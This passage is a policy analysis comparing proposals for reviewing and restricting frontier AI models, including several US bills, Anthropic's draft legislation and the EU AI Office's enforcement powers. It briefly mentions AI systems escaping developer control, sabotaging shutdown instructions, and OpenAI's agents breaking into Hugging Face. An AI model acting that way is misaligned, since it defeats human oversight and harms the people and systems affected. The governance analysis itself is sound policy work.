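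A maximum of 60 days is short. *Certified Safe* notes that Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration 60 days to reject an unsafe drug in 1938, but extended the period to 180 days in 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused birth defects, mostly abroad. The comparison isn't exact, since testers can question a model thousands of times in an afternoon, whereas a drug's side effects may take months to appear. But if an AI review turned up something unexpected in its seventh week, the NSA would have very little time to investigate.

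The bill will probably lapse when this Congress ends in January, as Romney's did, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) predicts that the new Democratic majorities will press for legislation on frontier model safety, but that divided government makes its scope and timing uncertain. Committees may also compete for control. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a report that some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a proposed select panel on AI to protect their jurisdictions. Gottheimer's bill already falls under two committees, Energy and Commerce and Intelligence.

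### Rasser's statutory agency

In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, the national-security analyst Martijn Rasser (2026) argues that the June shutdown revealed two gaps in American law. The government had no trusted way to check Amazon's report about Fable 5 and no power designed for acting on such a report. Rasser wants Congress to fill both gaps because filling one would not fix the other. Officials with only an evaluator would still use export controls whenever it found something alarming, while a new power without an evaluator would let them restrict models without reliable findings. CAISI currently evaluates models but has no such power.

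Rasser treats the two problems as separate but would give both to one agency. CAISI would be its technical core, with fixed terms for its leaders and protected funding. He agrees with critics that CAISI is too politicised now to be a credible regulator, because the Commerce secretary can dismiss its leaders at will, and he sees this as the reason to pass a statute.

The agency would normally have 30 days before release to review a model, with third-party validation and written findings. If it learned of a credible, acute threat, it could open a 72-hour emergency review and then issue a temporary order requiring the developer to reduce the risk. Independent evaluators would check the finding, and the agency would have to issue a written determination within 30 days. The government would bear the burden of proof throughout. An order would lapse if the agency missed a deadline, and the courts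 could review the result. Rasser also wants remedies that fit the problem, so the agency might require only a patch and monitoring for a narrow jailbreak, a trick that gets around a model's safeguards.

In the June case, the plan's 30-day limit would not have ended the Commerce Department's restriction any sooner, because it lasted only 18 days. The plan would have helped earlier, by requiring the agency to examine Amazon's claim within three days. If the agency had found only one narrow technique, an order to patch the model could have left both products on sale.

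Rasser's agency would also be most exposed to prejudgment in the emergency procedure, because it would decide that a threat was credible and then, three days later, act on its own suspicion. Outside validation is the main check, but the agency would also accredit the third-party evaluators, and a firm that depends on it for accreditation may hesitate to contradict it. Gottheimer's doubt about security clearances applies here too, since an evaluator without a clearance could not validate a finding that rested on classified evidence.

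Critics object that industry would capture any such agency, or that whoever held power would politicise it. Rasser replies that the present system is already captured, since one company's unvalidated claims led the government to shut down another company's product. That is a fair answer to people who want no agency, but it does less to justify giving one agency both roles. A captured agency with both roles could protect a favoured developer at either step, by not reviewing its model or by approving the model after a review.

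Rasser's case for a new statute is stronger. Under the major questions doctrine, American courts expect clear authorisation from Congress before the executive decides matters of great economic and political importance. The doctrine was central to the Supreme Court's decision in February 2026 to strike down the administration's emergency tariffs, and Legion LegalTech relied on it in its suit over Fable 5. He also cites a *Harvard Law Review* analysis for the point that the software never leaves the country when a foreigner prompts a model on an American server. If courts accepted these arguments, an agency that ruled on models under powers written for export control could lose its authority in the first serious case.

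### A threshold instead of a screener

*Certified Safe* proposes a certification process based on the Federal Aviation Administration's approval of new aircraft types. Any model that a developer plans to train with more computation than some large threshold enters the process, so no official picks out models. The regulator's only role is to rule on the models that enter, which it does twice.

The regulator's first ruling comes before training starts. To get a Training Authorization, the developer submits details of the model, a timeline and estimates of how the model's capabilities will progress, and the regulator verifies that agreed safety and security measures are in place. Early control matters because someone could steal the model before its release, or the developer could use it internally without approval. If the trained model meets the regulator's requirements, the developer receives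 a deployment card that specifies how it may legally deploy the model, along with instructions for keeping it safe afterwards.

*Certified Safe* lists five main challenges to its scheme, one of which is that the threshold may be a weak filter. It recommends research into better ways to filter out safe models, but a better filter might bring back some of the discretion that the threshold removes.

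An automatic threshold may not remove prejudgment either. By the time of the final ruling, the regulator has authorised the training run, negotiated the tests with the developer and monitored the work. *Certified Safe* put the cost of training the most capable models at more than $100 million in 2024 and projected $1 billion for a single model by 2027. An official who approved such a project at the outset may find it hard to refuse the finished model, whereas one who referred a suspicious model for review is more likely to lean towards refusal. A written list of requirements helps in both cases, because outsiders can see whether the model met them.

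*Certified Safe* cites only two deaths in American commercial aviation between 2010 and 2024. That count leaves out the 346 people who died in Boeing 737 MAX crashes in Indonesia and Ethiopia in 2018 and 2019. The US Federal Aviation Administration had certified that aircraft too.

The four proposals compare as follows.

| | Who screens | Who rules | Deadline | Default rule | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
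| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act (2024) | 10²⁶ threshold, then the Under Secretary | The Under Secretary | 90 days, and 90 more for a re-review | Not stated; release apparently allowed | Secretary of Commerce; no express court review |
| American AI Security Act (2026) | Commerce regulations, written in coordination with the NSA and others | The NSA, in effect | 30 days, plus one extension of 30 | Release allowed | Not reported |
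| Rasser's agency (2026) | The agency, at least in emergencies | The agency | 30 days; 72 hours for an emergency review | Restrictions lapse | The courts |
| *Certified Safe* (2024) | Compute threshold | The regulator | None in its summary | Release forbidden until approval | None in its summary |

If reviewers still can't agree on whether a model is dangerous when their time runs out, the model stays off the market under *Certified Safe*, because the developer has not shown that it meets the requirements. Under the other three proposals, it would probably be released. This difference can affect which models are reviewed as well as which are released. If a late review ends in release, an agency has little reason to open more reviews than its staff can finish. Where the same officials make both decisions and no standard defines when a review is necessary, as in the 2024 bill, they can meet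 their deadlines by referring fewer models.

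## American proposals that divide the steps

Other proposals for Congress divide the work among private evaluators, a government department and, in one case, a judge. Most would let developers release a model without prior approval and let the government step in only if someone found a serious danger.

### A judge decides

In October 2026 Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that Anthropic was showing to members of Congress. According to TechSpot's summary of Politico's report, *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically examine each developer and its frontier models. An evaluator that found an imminent risk of a listed kind would have 72 hours to report it to the department. The department would then have to present the evidence to a federal district judge in Washington, who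 would decide whether to stop the model's release.

The threshold for stopping a model is high. According to a law firm's summary, Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the model would have to pose a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The harm would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. The government could act before any harm occurred. But no incident that the leading companies have disclosed so far has caused harm on that scale, so the department would have to argue from test results.

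Commerce would be the only federal body able to suspend the model, and it could do so only through the court. Lutnick therefore could not have taken Fable 5 off the market by letter on the ground that it was dangerous. He would have needed to show a judge his evidence, and Amazon's report of one narrow technique would probably not have met the threshold. Anthropic has an obvious interest in such a rule because it lost two products overnight four months before the draft became public.

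Under this draft, the evaluator refers a case to the department, which acts as a kind of prosecutor, and a judge rules on it. TechSpot's account suggests that the department must go to court once it has a report, whereas Baker Botts describes court only as the one route open to it. The difference matters because, if the department has a choice, a Commerce secretary could protect a developer by not acting on the report.

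Each extra step also adds a chance to miss a dangerous model. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the evaluators report 9 out of 10 dangerous models, the department takes 8 of those to court and the judge halts 7. Three stay on the market, although each body handled about nine in ten of its cases correctly. The same steps reduce the chance of halting a safe model by mistake, which is presumably why a developer would want them.

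The draft grew out of a longer list of options in Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), published in June. The framework proposed rules for developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Under one option, a government agency could seek fines or a ban on releasing further models if a developer had not published the required reports, if its evaluator was unqualified or had too little time or access, or if an assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe. To prevent overreach, the framework suggested requiring the agency to sue for these remedies and forbidding it to act on its own assessment of the risk.

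According to TechSpot and Baker Botts, the October draft keeps the lawsuit but allows a halt only for the gravest risks. Neither source mentions a power to hold back a model because the developer gave its evaluator too little access. If the draft lacks that power, the gap is serious, because an evaluator with limited access will usually find fewer problems to report.

### From a judge to an agency

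On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), with what he called an early outline of possible legislation. The outline lists five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace for the whole frontier.

The outline gives the government more power than the October draft does. It would require frontier models to be tested by government agencies, third parties they license, or both. The government could block a model's release, or a company's internal training or use of it, if the risk to the public was "unacceptable", according to passages quoted in Stanton (2026), *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. Amodei doesn't define "unacceptable" by a dollar figure or number of deaths. He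 wants these decisions to go through a "well-defined administrative process", whereas the October draft uses a judge.

The ruling would move from a judge to an agency, though a court could still review the result. If the same agency also tested the models and chose which ones needed a closer look, the scheme would be close to the single office in Romney's 2024 bill. The outline allows the steps to be divided, because licensed third parties could do the testing, but it doesn't require this.

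Two of the principles would also create new screening decisions. Amodei suggests a waiting period before a developer could use a model "with significantly greater capabilities" to improve later ones. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), a Japanese report on the essay, puts the wait at about 60 to 90 days, which the responsible agency could extend. Somebody would have to decide which gains in capability were significant. Amodei would also block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story. Whoever set those thresholds would be screening models well before their release.

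Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, but a law along these lines would still need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton he expects the administration to veto any AI regulation Congress passes.

### A Cabinet secretary decides

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July, uses fixed numbers to decide which developers it covers. It defines a frontier developer as anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. A "large" frontier developer has also taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over the past three years. For a "very large" one, those thresholds are $5 billion and $10 billion.

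A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise these thresholds by regulation but not lower them, and so could exempt developers from the rules but not extend the rules to more developers.

Private firms would do the evaluating. Each large developer would publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor every year to check its compliance. A very large developer would also retain an independent verification organisation, a private evaluator licensed by the Under Secretary, to judge whether the framework and the company's safeguards were good enough. The verifier would report to the developer and the Under Secretary simultaneously, at least every six months. Its test would be whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, so a very useful model could pass with a level of risk that would be too high for a less useful one.

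The bill does not require approval before release. A developer must publish a report on a new model by the day it deploys the model, and a large developer must also have registered with the Under Secretary and paid a fee. The bill gives the Under Secretary no power to refuse a registration. However, the Under Secretary may order an extra assessment of a very large developer at any time, for instance after a safety incident or a substantial change to a model. The Under Secretary can therefore choose which of these developers get extra scrutiny, but that scrutiny is another private assessment rather than a ruling.

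The Secretary of Commerce can block a release only in an emergency. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary may then suspend or restrict the model's development, deployment or internal use. The Secretary may also act without a referral, and has no duty to act on one. The definition of catastrophic risk is close to the one in Anthropic's draft and uses the same figures of 50 people and $1 billion.

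The emergency procedure has several stages:

- The Secretary may issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination. It lasts up to 45 days.
- The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary, or an officer the Secretary chooses, holds it, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request.
- To continue the restriction, the Secretary must make a written finding and issue a final order. It lasts 90 days, and the Secretary may renew it on a new finding.
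- The developer can then challenge the final order in the federal district court in Washington, which may overturn it if it is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful.

The FRONTIER Act separates evaluation from ruling, but in an emergency it lets one person raise the concern, hear the developer's objections and rule on them. Courts may not review the case before the final order, except on constitutional claims. A restriction as long as the 18-day one on Fable 5 could therefore begin and end without judicial review. The developer would still be better off than Anthropic was in June, because the Secretary would have to hand over the information behind the order at the hearing, bear the burden of proof and state in the order what would get it lifted.

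These orders would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But a later secretary could cite the risk that foreign military intelligence would obtain the models, as Lutnick did to justify his June letter, and argue that the Act did not apply.

The AI Kill Switch Act, which Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced in the same week, gives an emergency power to the Secretary of Homeland Security instead. According to Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, it also uses fixed thresholds to determine which developers it covers. The system must have taken more than $100 million of computing power to develop, at commercial cloud prices, and the company must earn at least $500 million a year from it. The bill does not provide for an evaluator to examine models before release.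 Developers would have to keep the technical means to slow, restrict or shut down their systems, and do so when the Secretary orders it.

The Secretary would decide both whether a "covered incident" had occurred and what the developer must do about it, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. The threshold is much lower than in the FRONTIER Act. Ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage from unintended AI conduct would be enough, and some incidents would qualify without any damage, such as a system sabotaging an instruction to shut down. Any order would have to be proportionate to the incident, so the Secretary might begin by disabling a single capability.

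This power is more about recalling models than deciding whether to release them. A model that has never been on sale has no revenue, so the Act, as Anadolu describes it, would probably not cover it. Congress would also have to reconcile the two bills before passing both, because the FRONTIER Act would bar Homeland Security from acting against an imminent catastrophic risk unless another law expressly made an exception.

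### Private auditors and an industry regulator

The Center for AI Policy, a nonpartisan research organisation, proposed that the government rule on models before their release. Its *Model Legislation* (2025), written for congressional offices to borrow from, would have independent private auditors produce the evidence and the government decide whether to grant a permit. It also provides for a dedicated government office and emergency powers.

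Under Anthropic's draft, a model stays on the market if its evaluator reports no imminent risk, and the Commerce Department has no grounds to go to court. Under a permit system, by contrast, the permit office needs an audit before it can approve a model, so it has a chance to notice if the audit is inadequate. However, every model within the scheme has to wait, and the office needs people who can tell a good audit from a bad one.

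A plan reported in 2026 would rely much more on industry. It would set up an industry-run regulator modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private body that oversees American brokers. Member firms fund FINRA through fees, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, supervises it. An AI counterpart could pay higher salaries than CAISI can, but if it chose models for review, examined them and ruled on their release, it would hold the dual role while depending on money from the companies it judged.

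Another objection is constitutional. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, Congress may let a private body help regulate an industry only if a government agency keeps control of the decisions. In 2024, in a case brought by the brokerage Alpine Securities, the federal appeals court in Washington held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the Commission could review the decision. A private AI regulator whose bans took effect immediately would be open to the same challenge. Congress could address this by requiring a federal agency to confirm each ban first. The industry body would then examine models and make recommendations, and the agency would rule on them.

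| | Who is covered | Who evaluates | Who may halt a model | Ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft bill (October 2026) | The largest developers | Registered evaluators | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | Near-term risk of over $1 billion in damage, or over 50 people killed or seriously injured |
| Amodei's principles (November 2026) | Developers at or near the frontier | Agencies, licensed third parties or both | The government, by an administrative process | Unacceptable risk to the public |
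| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Developers above fixed thresholds | Private auditors and licensed verifiers | The Commerce Secretary, with court review later | Imminent catastrophic risk |
| AI Kill Switch Act (July 2026) | Developers above fixed thresholds | Nobody before release | The Homeland Security Secretary | A covered incident |
| Center for AI Policy's model law (2025) | The largest AI systems | Private auditors | A government office | No permit, or an emergency |

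### Who pays the evaluator

An evaluator that wants another contract has a reason not to find an imminent catastrophe. Anthropic's draft allows the developer to pay its evaluator as long as this does not affect the evaluator's independence. That condition is hard to enforce, because a developer can hire a different evaluator the next year without ever having asked for a lenient report. The later steps cannot make up for a missed referral, so even a faultless judge would not help if commercial pressure kept evaluators from reporting a danger.

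In its June framework, Anthropic acknowledges the problem of "evaluator shopping", in which companies look for the least demanding evaluator. It suggests that government agencies rate the evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random, particularly in high-stakes cases. It also suggests paying evaluators from a common industry fund and making their staff wait before taking jobs with developers. Neither TechSpot nor Baker Botts mentions random assignment or a common fund when describing the October draft. If the draft lacks them, Anthropic has left out its best answer to this problem.

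Both measures have worked in another field. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid their own pollution auditors, and the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan found that these auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. In a two-year experiment, the economists had the auditors for some factories randomly assigned, paid from a central fund and spot-checked. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and their factories polluted less. The result may not carry over fully to AI, because a lenient report on a frontier model is harder to expose than a false pollution reading. Anyone with the right instrument can repeat the reading, but two competent evaluators may honestly disagree about a model.

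The FRONTIER Act relies mainly on licensing. The Under Secretary must revoke a verifier's licence if models it has verified turn out to lack adequate safeguards, unless the verifier pointed out the problem and the developer failed to fix it. The Under Secretary can also order a second assessment to check the first. But the very large developers choose their own verifiers, and the bill leaves the detailed rules on conflicts of interest to the Under Secretary. It also protects licensed verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except for wilful misconduct that led to death or serious injury. Few firms might accept the work without this protection, but it removes one of the usual reasons for an auditor to be careful.

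The Great American AI Act, a longer draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act, would have funded government experts to evaluate and validate the audit results, according to the Cato Institute. The FRONTIER Act drops that provision, so any second opinion would come from another private assessment. Some in the industry thought the earlier draft was too intrusive. In the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, Patrick Hedger of the trade group NetChoice objected that its audits could put trade secrets at risk.

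The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports audits but doubts that a legal duty to test models and bring in outsiders would change much, because the major developers already do both. He also worries that a company could follow the wording of a reporting rule while defeating its purpose, and notes that Anthropic wrote a separate framework to comply with California's law in addition to the policy it already had.

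The best defence of private evaluators is that the government does not yet have enough people to replace them. Anthropic's framework presents them partly as a temporary measure, since a government agency might eventually take over the work. A government screener would also have its own reasons to refer too few models for full review, such as a short deadline or a minister's friendship with a developer. These arguments support using private evaluators but not letting developers choose them, because even an agency with a small staff could assign the evaluators and collect the fees.

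### Whether a court can keep up

The main advantage of Anthropic's draft is that the judge has no part in the referral and so has no earlier judgment to defend. But a court might be too slow. Judge Lin took about five months to rule on the Pentagon's action against Anthropic, and Amodei says that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Under the draft, a delay would also put the public at risk, because a dangerous model already on sale would stay on sale until the judge stopped it.

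Anthropic's framework offers two remedies. Courts could fast-track these lawsuits, or the agency could impose a temporary restriction that would lapse unless a court upheld it within a set period. American judges already issue temporary restraining orders within days, and sometimes hours, when the evidence is strong enough. The FRONTIER Act goes further by letting the Secretary act first and bringing in the court afterwards. That protects the public sooner, but a developer whose model is safe could lose several weeks of sales because of a mistake.

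Judges are not experts in AI, but they would not have to test the model. They would have the evaluator's report and the developer's reply, and could hear expert witnesses, as they do in patent cases. Sending every case to one court in Washington would help its judges build experience, though a threshold of $1 billion or 50 casualties might leave too few cases for that.

A bigger difficulty is that the two sides would be unequal. The developer knows its model better than anyone and can pay for the best witnesses. The Commerce Department would have one evaluator's report and whatever help CAISI could give on its present budget. If the department could not explain why the developer's tests were inadequate, an impartial judge might well let a dangerous model stay on the market.

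## The European AI Office

A developer does not need approval to sell a general-purpose AI model in the European Union. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, requires the makers of the most capable models to notify the European Commission, test their models and reduce the risks, but lets them release a model without waiting for a reply. The Commission, the EU's executive, can step in later. It acts through its AI Office, which is part of the Commission rather than a separate agency.

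The Office still both decides which models carry extra duties and enforces those duties, and it can go as far as taking a model off the market. National regulators cannot overrule it, because the Commission has exclusive competence over general-purpose models, as the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) restates.

### How a model gets extra duties

The Act calls its top category "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The European Commission uses "systemic risk" to mean a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models of the day, or from others with an equivalent impact. Under Article 51, a model belongs in the category if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has high-impact capabilities.

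Under Article 52, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. Companies plan large training runs in advance, so the notice should normally arrive well before release. In the notice, the developer may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The burden is on the developer, and if the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, the classification stands. Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's answer.

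The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The criteria, listed in an annex to the Act, include the model's size, benchmark results and number of business users, so the Commission could designate a small model with unusual skills. The Commission may also amend the annex and the compute threshold, although the European Parliament or the Council, where national governments sit, can block a change within three months. Under Romney's 2024 bill, only Congress could have changed the threshold.

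The scientific panel has 60 members, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. All must be independent of AI providers. Under Article 90, the panel may send the Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or belongs in the top category. The alert must give facts and reasons. The Commission may then investigate but doesn't have to, and it can start a case without an alert. The Commission also chose the panel's members, who serve renewable 24-month terms, according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel* (2025). An expert who hopes for a second term may be reluctant to embarrass the Commission.

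Once a model is classified, its developer must review it. Article 55, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires the developer to run evaluations, including tests in which people attack the model, and then to reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The government does its own full review only if the Office opens an evaluation.

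### Choosing a model to evaluate

The Office has much more discretion in choosing which models to evaluate than in classifying them. Under Article 92, it may evaluate a model to check the developer's compliance if the information it has already requested is insufficient. It may also evaluate a classified model to investigate systemic risks, "in particular" after an alert from the panel. This second ground requires no minimum level of suspicion. The Office must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, but the Board has no veto.

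The Office needs some discretion over which models to evaluate. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that its evaluation unit had 36 people in July. The number of models above the threshold keeps growing, so most classified models will probably never get a government evaluation. The Act has no procedure for appealing a decision not to open one.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets the procedural rules for evaluations and fines. When the Office evaluates a model, the regulation allows it to demand the source code, the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), access to the infrastructure that hosts the model, and any access that the developer's own employees have. The Office can also make the developer switch off logging so that the company cannot see which tests the Office is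 running.

The Commission may appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation. Before appointing one, it must consider the expert's contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months, and the developer may object in writing if it doubts the expert's independence or competence. The Commission may also appoint members of the scientific panel directly. The procedural rules do not bar a panel member who supported an alert about a model from later evaluating that model.

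### Orders and fines

Under Article 93, the Commission may "request" that a developer comply with its general duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but a developer that refuses can be fined.

Read literally, the conditions make it easier for the Commission to demand a recall than to demand that a developer reduce a systemic risk, even though a recall is the heavier measure. The Commission can demand a recall if it considers the step "necessary and appropriate", but it can demand risk reduction only after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". EU judges would probably narrow this gap, because they require public authorities to act proportionately, but an official who wanted a model withdrawn quickly could still try to rely on the weaker condition.

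Many cases may end in negotiation. The Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer, who may offer commitments to reduce the risk. The Commission can then make these binding and close the case. OpenAI also negotiated with officials over GPT-5.6 in June 2026, but nobody turned the result into a formal decision that a court could review.

Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million. To impose a fine, the Commission must find that the developer broke the rules intentionally or negligently. Before it decides, it must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow a reply.

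### An emergency power to stop a release

The EU does not require approval before a model is released, but the procedural rules the Commission adopted on 20 July 2026 give it an emergency power close to a ruling on release. Even before opening proceedings, the Commission may order interim measures against a developer, which can include keeping a model off the market. There must be an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and the Commission must make a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence points to one at first sight. The rules entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

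The veto depends on an infringement, so a dangerous model is not enough by itself. A developer that had done everything the Act requires could argue that the Commission had no ground for an interim order. But the duty to reduce systemic risks is so broad that a seriously dangerous model will often be evidence of a breach.

A developer could also challenge the legal basis for an interim order. Legislators authorised the Commission to write detailed rules for evaluations and for proceedings that may end in a fine, but Articles 92, 93 and 101 do not mention interim measures. The Commission could answer that Article 93 already allows it to restrict a model, so an interim order would only impose that restriction earlier. The EU courts would have to settle the dispute.

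Prejudgment is a greater danger with interim measures than anywhere else in the European scheme. The officials who make the first finding may then investigate whether they were right, and having blocked a product gives them a reason to hope they were. The rules put no time limit on an interim measure, whereas the Commerce Secretary's first order under the FRONTIER Act would lapse after 45 days.

### What protects the developer, and when

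The procedural safeguards are strongest just before a fine and weaker at the earlier steps.

| | Classification | Evaluation | Restriction or withdrawal | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right to reply | With the notice, for models above the threshold | May object to an outside expert | General right to be heard, except in urgent cases | In writing, with at least 21 days |
| Access to the file | No specific rule | No specific rule | No specific rule | After the preliminary findings |
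| Reassessment on request | Designated models only, after six months | None | None stated | None stated |
| Scientific panel | May send an alert | May send an alert; members may evaluate | No stated role | No stated role |
| EU courts | Review of legality | Review of legality | Review of legality | Full review, including the amount |

At the screening stage, only a developer whose model the Commission has designated may request a reassessment. It must wait at least six months after the decision, which is a long time in this industry, and give reasons that have arisen since the decision. It cannot use the request to argue that the Commission was wrong from the start. That limit may be sensible, because officials are poor judges of their own mistakes and a court can hear that argument instead.

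A developer facing a fine gets the best protection, but that protection is limited. Its reply may be up to 50 pages long, plus annexes. The procedural rules provide for neither an oral hearing nor a hearing officer, the official who protects the parties' rights in the Commission's merger cases. The developer can see the file only after the Office has written down its preliminary view. Its outside lawyers and technical experts may then read most documents unredacted, under a duty of confidentiality, but they cannot see the internal documents of the Commission, the Board or the scientific panel. The developer might therefore never learn that the panel was divided or that an evaluator doubted the case.

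These detailed safeguards apply only to fines. A developer facing a restriction or withdrawal has to rely on the more general rights that Article 94 borrows from a 2019 EU regulation on product safety checks. Under that regulation, an authority must state its grounds and normally allow at least ten working days for a reply, but in an urgent case it may act first and hear the company afterwards. It seems wrong that developers have weaker protection against these measures than against fines, since losing the European market could cost them far more. In Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam similarly says that an order to stop using an AI system could do more harm than a fine. He expects corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year.

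Court review is also stronger for fines than for designations or withdrawals. The Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. When a developer challenges a designation or a withdrawal, the judges check whether the decision was lawful but generally leave complex technical assessments to the Commission. The decision stays in force during the case unless the judges suspend it, and these cases commonly take more than a year.

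Under these rules, the same officials may classify a model, choose it for evaluation, judge the results and draft the decision to fine its developer. The Commission could assign these steps to different teams, but the procedural rules do not require it to.

### The July 2026 amendments

In July 2026, Parliament and the Council amended the AI Act through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI. They left the articles on classifying, evaluating and restricting models unchanged but extended the Office's responsibility for AI systems, the finished products that companies build on models. The Office now supervises many of the systems that a developer builds on its own model, as well as those that form part of very large online platforms and search engines.

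The legislators required approval before sale for a few of these systems. The Office is responsible for testing a system before it goes on the market if the law classes it as high-risk and requires an outside assessment, as it does for some biometric systems. But the Omnibus requires the Commission to entrust the tests to "notified bodies", the organisations that certify products under EU law. The Commission remains responsible and can withdraw the work from a body that does it badly. The rules for most high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027, so nobody yet knows how well this division of work functions.

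The amendments also give the makers of these systems protections that model developers lack. Before the Office formally finds that a system breaks the rules, it must send preliminary findings that explain the measures it is considering, whether or not it plans a fine. It must also publish the decision, while Articles 93 and 101 contain no duty to publish decisions about models. The legislators evidently thought these safeguards were workable, and the Commission could adopt them for models voluntarily.

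### The first months of enforcement

The Office's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. Models on the market before August 2025 are exempt from enforcement until August 2027, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*.

The Office sent its first formal requests for information in August, on the 29th according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* and on the 24th according to the lawyer Andreas Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. One set covered safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The Commission has not named that set's recipients, but Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the world's most advanced models. The other set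 went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the Office.

Insufficient information is one of the two grounds for an evaluation, so a developer that answers these requests badly may in effect select itself for one. Mondaq's account mentions no designation, evaluation or fine, but says evaluations are expected to follow. Until the Office publishes more, outsiders cannot tell how it chooses among the models above the threshold.

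Others can also draw the Office's attention to a model. Staff and contractors of model developers can report problems anonymously, and companies that build products on someone else's model can complain that its developer has broken the rules. If the Commission opens proceedings after such a complaint and then wants to drop them, it must first hear the company that complained. This is one of the few checks on leniency in the scheme, though it doesn't apply if the Commission never opens proceedings. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate is the lead scientific adviser.

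### Political control and the case for one office

Because the Office is part of the Commission, it answers to commissioners, whom national governments nominate and who also handle trade, industry and relations with Washington. People in Brussels fear that these commissioners will be too lenient with American developers. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, and warned that the EU would face serious consequences. Researchers and campaign groups urged the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, and Virkkunen to use the new powers "with confidence and resolve", presumably expecting politicians to make the decisions.

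The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, complained about Europe's "silence" after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. The Office could not yet impose fines, so the silence is weak evidence of political interference. A Commission official told Soares that the Office would keep up a "constructive dialogue" with developers. That might mean good supervision or timidity, and the first few cases should help show which.

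A commissioner who wanted to protect a developer would find classification hard to manipulate, because it depends mostly on a compute threshold. It would be much easier not to open an evaluation, or to accept weak commitments. Splitting the evaluation and the ruling between two Commission departments would not solve this, since the same commissioners would oversee both.

The first argument for a single office is that staff are scarce. If 36 people are too few to evaluate every model above the threshold, dividing them between two bodies would weaken both. Judging whether a developer's safeguards are good enough also takes much the same knowledge as testing the model. When the legislators gave the Office more work in the Omnibus, they cited coherence, clarity and effectiveness. They also required that it get adequate resources, but named no figure. Classifying a model also does less harm than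 referring it would in an approval scheme, because the model can stay on sale while the developer carries out its duties. An official who classifies a model too readily burdens the developer but does not yet keep the model from the public.

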